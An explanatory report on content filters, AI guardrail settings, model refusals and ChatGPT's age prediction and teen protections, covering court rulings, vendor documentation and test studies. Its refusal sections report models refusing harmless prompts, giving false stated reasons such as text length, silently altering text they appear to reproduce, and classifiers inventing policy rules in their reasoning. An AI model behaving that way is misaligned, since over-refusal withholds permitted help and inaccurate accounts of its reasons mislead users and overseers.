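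The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes asking for proof of age. He reasoned that the law burdens adults only incidentally, because they have no right to avoid the age check even though they have a right to see much of the material. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but does not have to be the least restrictive option.

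That choice of test made the accuracy of filters almost irrelevant. Thomas was willing to assume that filters would be "equally or more effective" than age checks, and still upheld the law. Under *Ashcroft*, Texas would have needed evidence that filters worked less well than age checks. After *Paxton*, even a study showing that a filter blocked every pornographic page and nothing else would not by itself defeat a law like this one.

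Thomas distinguished *Ashcroft* on two main grounds. He argued that COPA operated as a ban because prosecutors could charge a website owner who had checked ages, and the owner would then have to raise the checks as a defence. He also noted that the facts in *Ashcroft* dated from 1999, when only two in five American households had internet access, whereas 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone by 2024. He cited Rehnquist's remark about embarrassment in libraries to answer the objection that age checks would deter adults from visiting these sites.

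Justice Elena Kagan's dissent called COPA a near-twin of the Texas law, because a website that checked ages could avoid liability under either. She would have applied strict scrutiny and asked whether any alternative protected children equally well while burdening adults less. She thought Texas might be right that filters could not match age checks, in which case the law could survive, but she objected that the majority had made it unnecessary to find out.

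A filter on a child's phone can also block pornography that the Texas law doesn't cover. The law exempts search engines and doesn't apply to social media sites on which less than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority replied that a state doesn't have to solve the whole problem at once.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited its reasoning to material that is obscene for minors, which states may keep from them. A law that restricted speech that minors have a right to see could still face strict scrutiny. Its challengers could then argue, as in *Ashcroft*, that filters chosen by parents would achieve the law's aim with less harm to speech, and error rates would matter again.

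### Filters that a state turns on by default

In 2021 Utah passed a law requiring phones and tablets to come with a filter already on, but it was to take effect only if five other states passed similar laws. Utah's Children's Device Protection Act, passed in 2024, applies to phones and tablets made in 2025 or later. It requires manufacturers to turn on a filter when a minor activates the device, and parents can turn it off. Legislators in other states, including Alabama, have proposed similar laws.

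These laws fall somewhere between CIPA and a filter that a parent has installed. Parents have the final say, which was important to both Kennedy and Reed, but the state sets the default, and the manufacturer chooses the classifier and its category definitions. A parent who never opens the settings has not decided anything about the filter. The device also has to establish whether its user is a minor, so adults may have to identify themselves. Kennedy saw not having to do so as one of the advantages of filters.

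*Paxton* does not settle whether such a law is constitutional. Texas required an age check for material that the state could lawfully keep from minors, but the earlier tests showed that filters also block some health pages and news articles that minors have a right to read. A court could treat these errors as incidental, because a parent can turn off the filter, or as the state's responsibility, because the state required manufacturers to turn it on.

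### Upload filters in the European Union

The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, has taken a firmer position on wrong blocks. *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) was about Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes large sharing platforms such as YouTube liable when users' uploads infringe copyright. To avoid liability, a platform must, among other things, make its "best efforts" to keep out works that copyright holders have identified. Poland argued that this forced platforms to screen every upload before it appeared, which would violate users' freedom of expression.

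The Court agreed that platforms with large numbers of uploads had no practical alternative to automatic filters, and that the rule therefore restricted freedom of expression. It still upheld Article 17 because the directive contains safeguards. The most important is that platforms must not block lawful uploads. The Court treated this as a result they must achieve, whereas they only have to make their best efforts to stop infringing uploads. It also held that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

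That is a demanding standard for software that works by matching. A program can recognize thirty seconds of a song in a video, but the video may still be lawful if it is a parody, a quotation or a review, all of which the directive protects. The Court therefore ruled that platforms cannot be required to block material if they would have to assess independently whether it was unlawful. In borderline cases, the upload should stay up, even though some infringing material will get through.

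The Court also gave complaints a smaller role than the American justices had in 2003. Article 17 entitles users to a quick complaint procedure in which a person reviews the decision, but the Court treated this as an additional safeguard for errors that still occur. Rehnquist's answer to overblocking had been that patrons could ask a librarian. The European judges expected the filter itself not to block lawful material, although they did not say what error rate would be acceptable.

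## How do content settings on AI models work, and how accurate are they?

Developers who build apps on an AI company's model usually send requests to it through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer guardrail models, which they call content filters, as part of this service. The developer chooses the filter settings for the app's users, who normally can't see them.

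### Three companies, two meanings of "high"

Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to filters in the Gemini API, lists five categories that developers can adjust: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and prompts designed to get around the filters. In each category, the filter rates the probability that the content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. "Block few" stops only content with a high rating, "Block some" adds medium, and "Block most" adds low. The rating doesn't measure how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe.

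Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from several companies, also filters by probability. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the classifier assigns each text a level of confidence that it is harmful, and the developer chooses a filter strength. High strength blocks any text classified as harmful with at least low confidence.

Microsoft's Azure filters sort hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high), and the developer picks the lowest level to block.

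| Service | What the level measures | Strictest level | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Probability of harm | "Block most" | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later |
| Azure | Severity of harm | "Low" | Medium for text models, low for image models |
| Amazon Bedrock | Probability of harm | "High" | The developer picks a strength for each category |

"High" is therefore the strictest level on Bedrock and the most lenient on Azure. Parts of Microsoft's own documentation reverse the Azure order. A table in Microsoft's guide to severity levels labels Low the "least restrictive setting" and High the "most restrictive", although the descriptions next to those labels show the opposite. Its setup instructions advise developers to "start restrictive" with higher severity thresholds, which would block less. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* has the correct order. A developer who trusted the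 labels and chose High for a children's homework app would let through everything except the most severe content.

The defaults differ too. Google leaves its adjustable filters off because it considers its newer models safe enough without them. A developer who moves an app from Azure to Gemini and keeps the default settings on both therefore loses Azure's default filtering without choosing to.

### One response under two rules

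On Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, the filters give each response a probability score and a severity score. Google's *Safety and content filters* shows a sample response that the filter blocked as dangerous content, with a probability score of 0.95 (high) and a severity score of 0.43 (medium).

Suppose a developer blocks only content rated "high". A rule based on probability blocks this response, but a rule based on severity, like Azure's, lets it through. The sentence about the slashing robot could get the opposite treatment, because the table assumes it has a low probability of being unsafe but a high severity.

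| Content | Probability | Severity | Probability rule | Severity rule | Either score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's sample response | High | Medium | Blocked | Let through | Blocked |
| "The robot slashed me up" | Low | High | Let through | Blocked | Blocked |

The last column shows how Google Cloud's "SEVERITY" method works. Despite its name, it blocks content if either the probability score or the severity score reaches the threshold, so it blocks at least as much as the probability rule at the same level. Google's documentation is inconsistent about the default method. The guide lists SEVERITY, but the *SafetySetting* reference page lists the probability score. The Google Cloud website, where developers can try out settings, uses only probability, so a developer who tests a level there and then uses it in code may get more blocks than expected.

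None of these rules weighs the two scores against each other as the threshold formula would. If a developer thinks a wrong block is as bad as missing a mild threat, and missing a severe threat is nine times as bad, the right thresholds are 0.5 for mild threats and 0.1 for severe ones. A mild threat with a probability of 0.4 should get through, and a severe one with a probability of 0.2 should be blocked. No single probability threshold can do both, because the mild threat has the higher probability.

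Azure's filters could not apply such a rule either, because they give developers a severity level but no probability. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that the missing probability also prevents outsiders from calculating some standard accuracy measures, which require a score for each item.

Google's guide also contains what looks like a wrongly blocked response. One code sample prompts the model to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With every category on the strictest setting, the filter blocked the response as harassment, with medium probability and medium severity. Google defines harassment as abusive comments that target another individual, so the block was wrong unless the response also insulted a person.

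### What a perfect filter would still block

Microsoft publishes its definitions with example sentences, so developers can check what each level covers. The low levels include some surprising content. In the hate category, the low level includes text that describes identity groups positively or defends them, as well as slurs quoted in research papers. In the sexual category, it includes medical diagnoses and personal accounts of sexual problems. In the self-harm category, the low-severity example is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice.

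On the strictest setting, a classifier that followed these definitions perfectly would block all of this. A developer might choose that setting for an app for teenagers, assuming that stricter is safer, and the app would block a teenager's request for help.

Even the default setting may block some ordinary schoolwork. The medium level of the violence category includes historical references to genocide and the Holocaust that don't endorse them, and references to known mass shootings. The same table lists history and education under "safe", so it's unclear from the definitions how a lesson about the Holocaust should be classified. The classifier may also lack the context it needs, because Azure checks the user's latest message for these harms, not the whole conversation.

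Filters also make errors that have nothing to do with definitions. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a complaint on Microsoft's website, a developer reports that the filter blocked a French sentence as "Sexual (medium)". The sentence told a chatbot to ask users whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you". French is one of the eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested its text filters. One complaint can't show how often this happens, and Google and Microsoft tell developers to test the filters on their own material.

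Amazon Bedrock makes it fairly easy to test what a filter would block. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode", in which the filter reports what it finds but blocks nothing. On Google Cloud, a developer who leaves the filters off gets no scores and so can't see what they would have blocked.

### Filters that stay on, and what users see

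Developers can't switch off every filter. Google always blocks content that endangers children, and on Google Cloud it also blocks certain personal information. On Azure, any customer can set the four main filters to block only high-severity content, but turning them off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply for approval, and according to *Configure content filters*, nobody can currently become one.

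Even when Azure's filter is on, a request goes through unfiltered if the filter breaks down or takes too long, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response then includes an error note, which the developer's program has to check for.

What users see when text is blocked depends mostly on the app. The Gemini API returns an error code and withholds the blocked text. Azure returns an error if it blocks a prompt. If it blocks a response already appearing on screen, the text stops partway through. The developer decides whether to explain the block to the user.

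On Bedrock, developers can write their own message for blocked content or use the default, which according to DZone, a website for programmers, is "Sorry, the model cannot answer this question". The default can be misleading, because the filter may have blocked the question before the model received it, or blocked an answer the model had already written. Users will probably conclude that the model refused, and a developer who believes them may switch to another model when the problem is the filter.

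### Writing the rule in words

All of these settings limit developers to categories someone else defined. A policy-following classifier lets developers define their own. It is a language model that labels content according to a written policy they supply when they use it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that anyone can download and run.

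An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples rather than from the policy itself, so someone has to retrain it if the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer submits the policy and the content together. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a label, and the developer decides how to use it. If the developer edits the policy, the model uses the new version for the next decision. A gaming forum could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating, a subject that Google's and Microsoft's categories don't cover.

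A policy for the thirteen-year-old's parent could block sexual role-play and allow factual answers about contraception. That would remove the mismatch between the provider's definition and the parent's, if someone can put the parent's wishes into words. The model could still misapply the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) announced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. Developers can read and rewrite the definitions in these policies, which libraries could not do with N2H2's filter.

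Developers can also read the model's reasoning, which may help them find an ambiguous sentence in their policy. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the policy.

### How often gpt-oss-safeguard is right

In an internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched OpenAI's own labels under every policy. OpenAI also used two public test sets, one from Markov and colleagues' 2022 work on moderation and another called ToxicChat, which consists of questions that people asked an open-source chatbot.

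| Model | Every policy correct | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (the original model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% score comes from a very strict test, in which a model must judge every policy correctly. If a model judged ten policies with 92.6% accuracy on each, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only 46.3% of the time (0.926^10). Ten is only an illustration, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. With ten policies, the gap between 46.3% and Safety Reasoner's 52.2% would come from a difference of about one percentage point per policy. A developer with a single policy would care about the accuracy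 on that policy, which this test doesn't measure.

F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall when they are far apart. The filter in the earlier 10,000-message example had a recall of 95% but a precision of 16%. Its F1 was therefore about 28%, even though 95% of its decisions were correct. F1 is more informative than accuracy for rare categories because it doesn't count the many harmless messages that the filter correctly let through.

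An F1 score doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. An F1 of 82.9% could come from precision and recall of about 83% each, from 99% precision and 71% recall, or from the reverse. These classifiers would suit quite different people choosing the settings. F1 also depends on the base rate, because precision does, so a classifier that scores well on a test set with many harmful items would score lower in ordinary traffic, where they are rarer.

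Training the larger model to follow policies raised its score by about 14 points on the internal test and by less than three on each public set. The internal test is closer to how the models are meant to be used, but it measures agreement with OpenAI's labels for OpenAI's policies. A developer's own policy may be vaguer, and the developer may read it differently.

OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Labels can convey distinctions that are hard to write down, so a written policy makes most sense for a rule that is new, changes often or has few examples. A provider that uses the same category for years, across millions of users, can afford to collect the labels.

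Reasoning about every message is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some launches shortly before October 2025, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier tuned to miss very little, then has Safety Reasoner review what it flags.

In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, suppose the fast classifier catches 99 of the 100 messages in the category and also flags 495 acceptable ones. The slower model then reads only those 594 messages. If it correctly flags 90% of the 99 and wrongly flags 5% of the 495, the system blocks 89 messages correctly and 25 wrongly. Precision rises from 17% to 78%, while recall falls from 99% to 89%. This calculation optimistically assumes that the slower model does equally well on messages the fast one misclassified.

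### What happens when the policy changes

Researchers have since tested whether classifiers follow a new policy or mostly apply rules they learned in training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this with pairs of policies that require different decisions about the same image. On one of its measures, a model gets credit only if it is right under both policies. A model that ignored the policy would give the same answer twice and get no credit, even though half of its answers would be correct.

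The image guardrail SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B scored 62.5 out of 100 on one group of policies in this benchmark and 39.5 on another, so a good score under some policies doesn't guarantee a good score under others. The researchers had kept the second group out of their own model's training, but a different team built SafeGuard-VL, so both groups may have been new to it.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports even larger swings. Llama Guard scored 100 under one of five policies, 42 under another and zero under the other three. A model that ignored the policy and applied its built-in rules could produce this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, scored 48.7 overall, higher than every established guardrail in the comparison and close to the 49.4 scored by the researchers' best model. Training a guardrail on one fixed set of rules may make it worse at following others.

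Some newer guardrails are designed to accept any policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested one of them, Shieldstral, a model with three billion parameters, by giving it the full policy and asking ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm. A post passed only if all ten scores were below 0.5, so each question added another chance of wrongly blocking an acceptable post. If each question had a false positive rate of 1% and the errors were independent, about 9.6% of acceptable posts would be blocked.

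### When a classifier changes the model

A classifier can also route a conversation to a different model from the one the user chose. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The announcement did not include a false positive rate.

Conversations with people in distress are rare, so a system that has to catch most of them will probably raise many false alarms. In the earlier example, about one in sixty of the self-harm classifier's alarms was correct. Even if its false positive rate fell from 5% to 1%, only about one in thirteen would be correct.

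That may be acceptable, because a miss could be serious. A wrongly routed user still gets an answer, though perhaps a slower or more careful one. But a user who picked a model for its style, or to compare it with another, doesn't get what they asked for. Unless the app tells them about the switch, they may think the model they chose has changed.

### Refusals from the model itself

Turning off every adjustable filter doesn't guarantee an answer, because language model developers also train their models to refuse some requests. These refusals have no threshold that an app developer can adjust. Google relies on this training when it leaves its filters off by default.

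A model's description of its own rules is a poor guide to what it will refuse. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared four models' stated policies in 45 categories of harm with their behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B described an absolute ban in 80% of the categories, but its behaviour matched its stated rules only about a quarter of the time.

The same study reports how often the models refused prompts from two collections meant to expose excessive caution. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so a perfect model would refuse 44% of them. GPT-4.1 refused 41%, DeepSeek-V3.1 38% and Llama 36%. These three rates don't show whether the models refused any safe prompts. The reasoning model o4-mini refused 76%, so even if it refused all 200 unsafe prompts, it must also have refused about 57% of the safe ones.

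The second collection, OR-Bench Hard, contains prompts that sound harmful but are not. Llama refused 30% of them, GPT-4.1 48%, DeepSeek 87% and o4-mini 100%. Mittal gives the size of the collection as 1,319 prompts in one place and 1,974 in another, and the larger set may include some harmful prompts. Even if all 655 extra prompts were harmful and the models refused every one, GPT-4.1 would still have refused at least 22% of the harmless prompts and DeepSeek about 80%.

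These minimums assume that nearly all responses were valid, since the published percentages leave out invalid ones. The 100% figure is also somewhat doubtful, because the study counted any response under 30 characters as a refusal, which would include an empty one. Mittal also used all four models through Azure, where Microsoft's filters are on by default, and the results don't show how many prompts a filter stopped before the model could respond.

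People wrote these prompts to sound dangerous, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Refusals on social issues

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly tested a classifier and the models separately. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, mostly ones the Pew Research Center studies, and added 20 that are heavily censored in China. In the summer of 2025 they began asking GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chatbot every two weeks to repeat each page word for word, and they added GPT-5 after its release in August. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can use with any model.

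| System | All pages refused or flagged | Pages on sensitive Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

The endpoint gave violence as the reason for 81.5% of its flags. It flagged descriptions of television police dramas and a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. OpenAI's written definition allows neutral descriptions of violence in context, so these flags probably misapplied it.

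GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 have nearly the same refusal rates, about 1.2% and 1.1%, when refusals that cite the length of the text are excluded. With those included, GPT-5 appears much less restrictive, as OpenAI had said it would be. Length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. It isn't clear that length was always the real cause. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its length, yet it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

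The study also doesn't fully separate models from filters. Some of GPT-5's refusals were error messages that referred to limited access "for safety reasons", and DeepSeek often returned the error "Content Exists Risk". These look more like blocks by a separate filter than answers from a model, but the study counts them together with the models' own refusals.

Some refusal rates changed without announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the endpoint showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was passing a law on abortion medication that week, but they have no evidence that OpenAI was responding to it.

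The percentages make these changes look larger than they are, because each topic has at most ten pages. The increase on Israel is no more than four additional refusals, and the increase on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

Models can also give different answers to the same request. To measure this, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular tests. Such a page could appear newly blocked or newly allowed by chance. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion probably increased, but they had no 100-run results from before the change for comparison.

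These rates all come from an unusual task, since few people ask a chatbot to recite a Wikipedia page. GPT-5 often refused to repeat a page but offered a summary, which might have been enough for someone who only wanted the information. However, the rates leave out responses in which a model seemed to comply but removed or replaced part of the text. A user who hadn't read the original would have no way to notice the change.

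## Do age prediction and parental alerts do what families are told?

Some controls depend on a classifier applied to the user rather than to the content. In January 2026 OpenAI began using one to predict whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The prediction determines which version of ChatGPT the person gets, so a mistake affects every control that differs between the two versions.

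### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals the model uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is usually active, their patterns of use over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about. Someone who gave an adult birth date can still end up in the under-18 version. The prediction can also change, so an adult may lose access to some content after months of normal use.

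The under-18 version turns on the sensitive-content switch described earlier, limits some features and removes ads. In its January announcement, OpenAI promised to "default to a safer experience" when it wasn't confident about someone's age or had incomplete information.

An adult misclassified as a teen can restore full access through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI either a date of birth or an "age prediction", which suggests that the selfie route relies on a second classifier. Once Persona confirms someone's age, OpenAI stops running its own prediction on the account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. 404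 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the loss of privacy when it announced the plan, calling it "a privacy compromise for adults" that was worth making.

Adults are much more likely than minors to report an age-prediction mistake. An adult whose account moves to the teen version gets an email and starts getting refusals. A 14-year-old misclassified as an adult gets no message and has little reason to complain.

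Errors in age prediction also limit how well the other controls can work. Suppose age prediction recognizes 88% of the minors who gave a false birth date, the teen version's filter blocks 90% of sexual role-play, and the adult version blocks none. Across all minors who gave a false birth date, ChatGPT would block only about 79% of sexual role-play (0.88 × 0.90). A perfect filter would raise that only to 88%. For an adult wrongly placed in the teen version, a better filter would only add unwanted blocks.

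### The 12% error rate

The best-known error rate for the system comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the Journal found that the system was "at one point" classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says the figure applied "at times". Neither account gives a date, test set or threshold for the figure, and the rate may have changed since it was measured. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

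Both articles put the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week. How many of them the system misclassified as adults depends on which minors the 12% rate covers, because teenagers who give their real age at sign-up go straight into the under-18 version. If half of all minors do this and the 12% applies only to the rest, the system misclassified about 6 million. If the 12% is an average over all minors, it misclassified 12 million, or 24% of the half who gave a false age.

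OpenAI has not published the share of adults it wrongly classifies as minors, and TechRadar's report of complaints doesn't include it either. Without that rate, the 12% is little help in judging the system, because OpenAI could reduce that figure to zero by putting everyone in the teen version. The table shows what three possible rates would mean for 100 million minors and 900 million adults, a total based on ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users by September 2026. Every row assumes that the system misses 12% of minors.

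| Adults classed as minors | Adults in the teen version | Minors in the teen version | Adults' share of the teen version | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 88 million | 9% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 88 million | 34% | 94.3% |
| 10% | 90 million | 88 million | 51% | 89.8% |

Commercial age-verification systems are between 92% and 97% accurate, according to research that The Next Web (2026) cites. A system in the middle row would fall within that range, so OpenAI's claim about industry standards could be true of a system that misses about one minor in eight.

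### What happened to adult mode

The 12% figure attracted attention because OpenAI was planning to rely on age prediction to keep minors out of erotic conversations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed in October 2025 to let adults use ChatGPT for erotica. The planned "adult mode" covered text but not images, audio or video. In January 2026 all eight members of the company's wellbeing council opposed it, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access.

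OpenAI delayed the launch of adult mode several times, then shelved it indefinitely in late March, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company wanted to wait for long-term research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. In September, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

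The figure of millions of minors in erotic chats was therefore a projection for a product that OpenAI never released. Adult mode would have made it more harmful to mistake a minor for an adult, without changing how often that happened. By the threshold formula, OpenAI should then have required stronger evidence before treating anyone as an adult, which would have put more adults in the teen version.

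### What ChatGPT for Teens promised

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens and said it was rolling it out to every user it could detect was under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The product is a bundle of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. Parents who link their account to their child's can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. They can also receive alerts about suicide, self-harm and, since September, eating disorders.

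Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, told Harrison Dupré that parents would take the announcement as a promise that the chatbot would tell them if their child was in trouble, would not act like the child's friend, and would not simply do the child's homework (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026).

In October, Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published its test of these features in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media is an advocacy group, but it also receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI reviewed a draft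 for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit requests for romantic or sexual role-play before and after the launch, and it generally did not help users harm themselves or engage in disordered eating. Its advice on puberty, coming out and friendships was mostly suitable for the user's age. This is close to what the parent of the thirteen-year-old in the first example wanted.

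Other protections were less consistent. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you" but answered as a partner would when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?" It declined to role-play a person threatening to harm herself with a gun, then narrated the scene in the next sentence.

The homework features failed even though ChatGPT usually recognized homework. With the tutoring mode off, it showed a reminder about the mode in 91% of runs but still completed all 80 assignments. During Study Hours, a teenager could get full answers by deleting the "@study" tag from the start of a message. OpenAI confirmed to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that it had deliberately made Study Hours easy to leave, after consulting teenagers and education experts. Its help page describes the setting as choosing when new chats *start* in Study mode, but a parent who sees "Study Hours" next to "Quiet Hours" could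 easily think a teenager can't bypass either. Even Quiet Hours stopped working if the teenager changed the device's time zone.

### A 13-year-old with an adult account

The Youth AI Safety Institute also tested age prediction by opening several accounts as 19-year-olds and spending seven days behaving like much younger users. In about 1,000 prompts, testers mentioned locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but it never moved the accounts to the teen version or asked for proof of age.

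OpenAI told Fried that it designed the system to rely on several signals and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. The test lasted only one week, so the system might still have classified the accounts as teen accounts later. Until then, OpenAI says, users get some added protection, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. At least for these users, the "safer experience" in the January announcement therefore means this weaker protection, and the testers saw no sign of it.

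OpenAI has good reason not to act on a single statement, since an adult might write "I'm 13" in a story, or a parent might ask a question on a child's behalf. Consistent statements over a week are harder to explain that way, and OpenAI could respond to them by asking the user to verify their age.

The test also showed that the chatbot can use a person's age in a reply while the account is still classified as an adult's. A parent who saw such a reply might reasonably assume that the teen protections were on. The account settings are a better guide because they show which age category ChatGPT is using.

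### Long conversations without an alert

In the Youth AI Safety Institute's main test of parental alerts, no parent account received an alert, although testers explicitly disclosed a crisis within the first few exchanges of each conversation. The institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, gave each a teenager's age, and linked each to a parent's account before the first message. Testers played four teenagers: one suicidal, one injuring herself and two with eating disorders. The suicidal teenager asked for a plan to end her life. Each conversation lasted a set time, from under five minutes to an hour.

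OpenAI objected that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked, which its help page didn't mention until after the institute's test. The company told ABC News that "the bulk" of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it doesn't give the numbers. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, written for the institute, Fowler (2026) says that alerts also failed well after the three hours had passed.

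The estimate of how many such conversations the system catches depends heavily on how many took place on accounts with working alerts. If 12 did, there would be less than a 5% chance of getting no alerts unless the system catches fewer than about 22% of such conversations. If only three did, the system could be catching as many as 63% by the same standard, which would still mean missing more than a third of explicit disclosures. OpenAI also didn't turn on eating-disorder alerts until September 10, so earlier conversations on that subject could not have triggered one.

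Alerts arrived on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. On the first, before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts and received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis disclosure and the other three days after it. On the second, after the launch, they sent 450 prompts and received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on that subject. In an earlier test, in November 2025, alerts took at least 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Alerts may be getting faster, but these four are too few to be sure.

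Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of the 990 prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Dividing the two alerts by those 541 prompts does not give a detection rate, because the psychiatrists were judging what the chatbot should tell the teenager, not whether it should alert a parent, and because a parent needs only one alert for a run of related messages.

The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a disclosure is. But the older accounts had also been linked for longer, contained far more prompts, and were paid, while the new ones were free. Any of these differences could explain the result. The inference would be worrying if correct, because a teenager who had used ChatGPT for months of homework would trigger no alert in a first crisis.

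It is also unclear whether the missing alerts were misapplications or mismatches. OpenAI describes the alerts as covering "limited high-risk situations". When Engadget asked which conversations about eating disorders would trigger one, the company said only that signs of "serious self-harm" could. If its unpublished definition requires a pattern over several days, the classifier may have applied it correctly to a 15-minute conversation, though few parents would guess that requirement from the description.

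### Crisis referrals in the chat

In its reply, ChatGPT can also refer the teenager to help. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch, using 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource.

| What the reply included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
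| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to speak to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the 74% figure. By that measure, a reply that urges a girl to tell her mother immediately counts as a miss if it mentions no other help. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, about 20 replies, is harder to dismiss as chance. Either change could also have come from an update to the underlying model between July and September.

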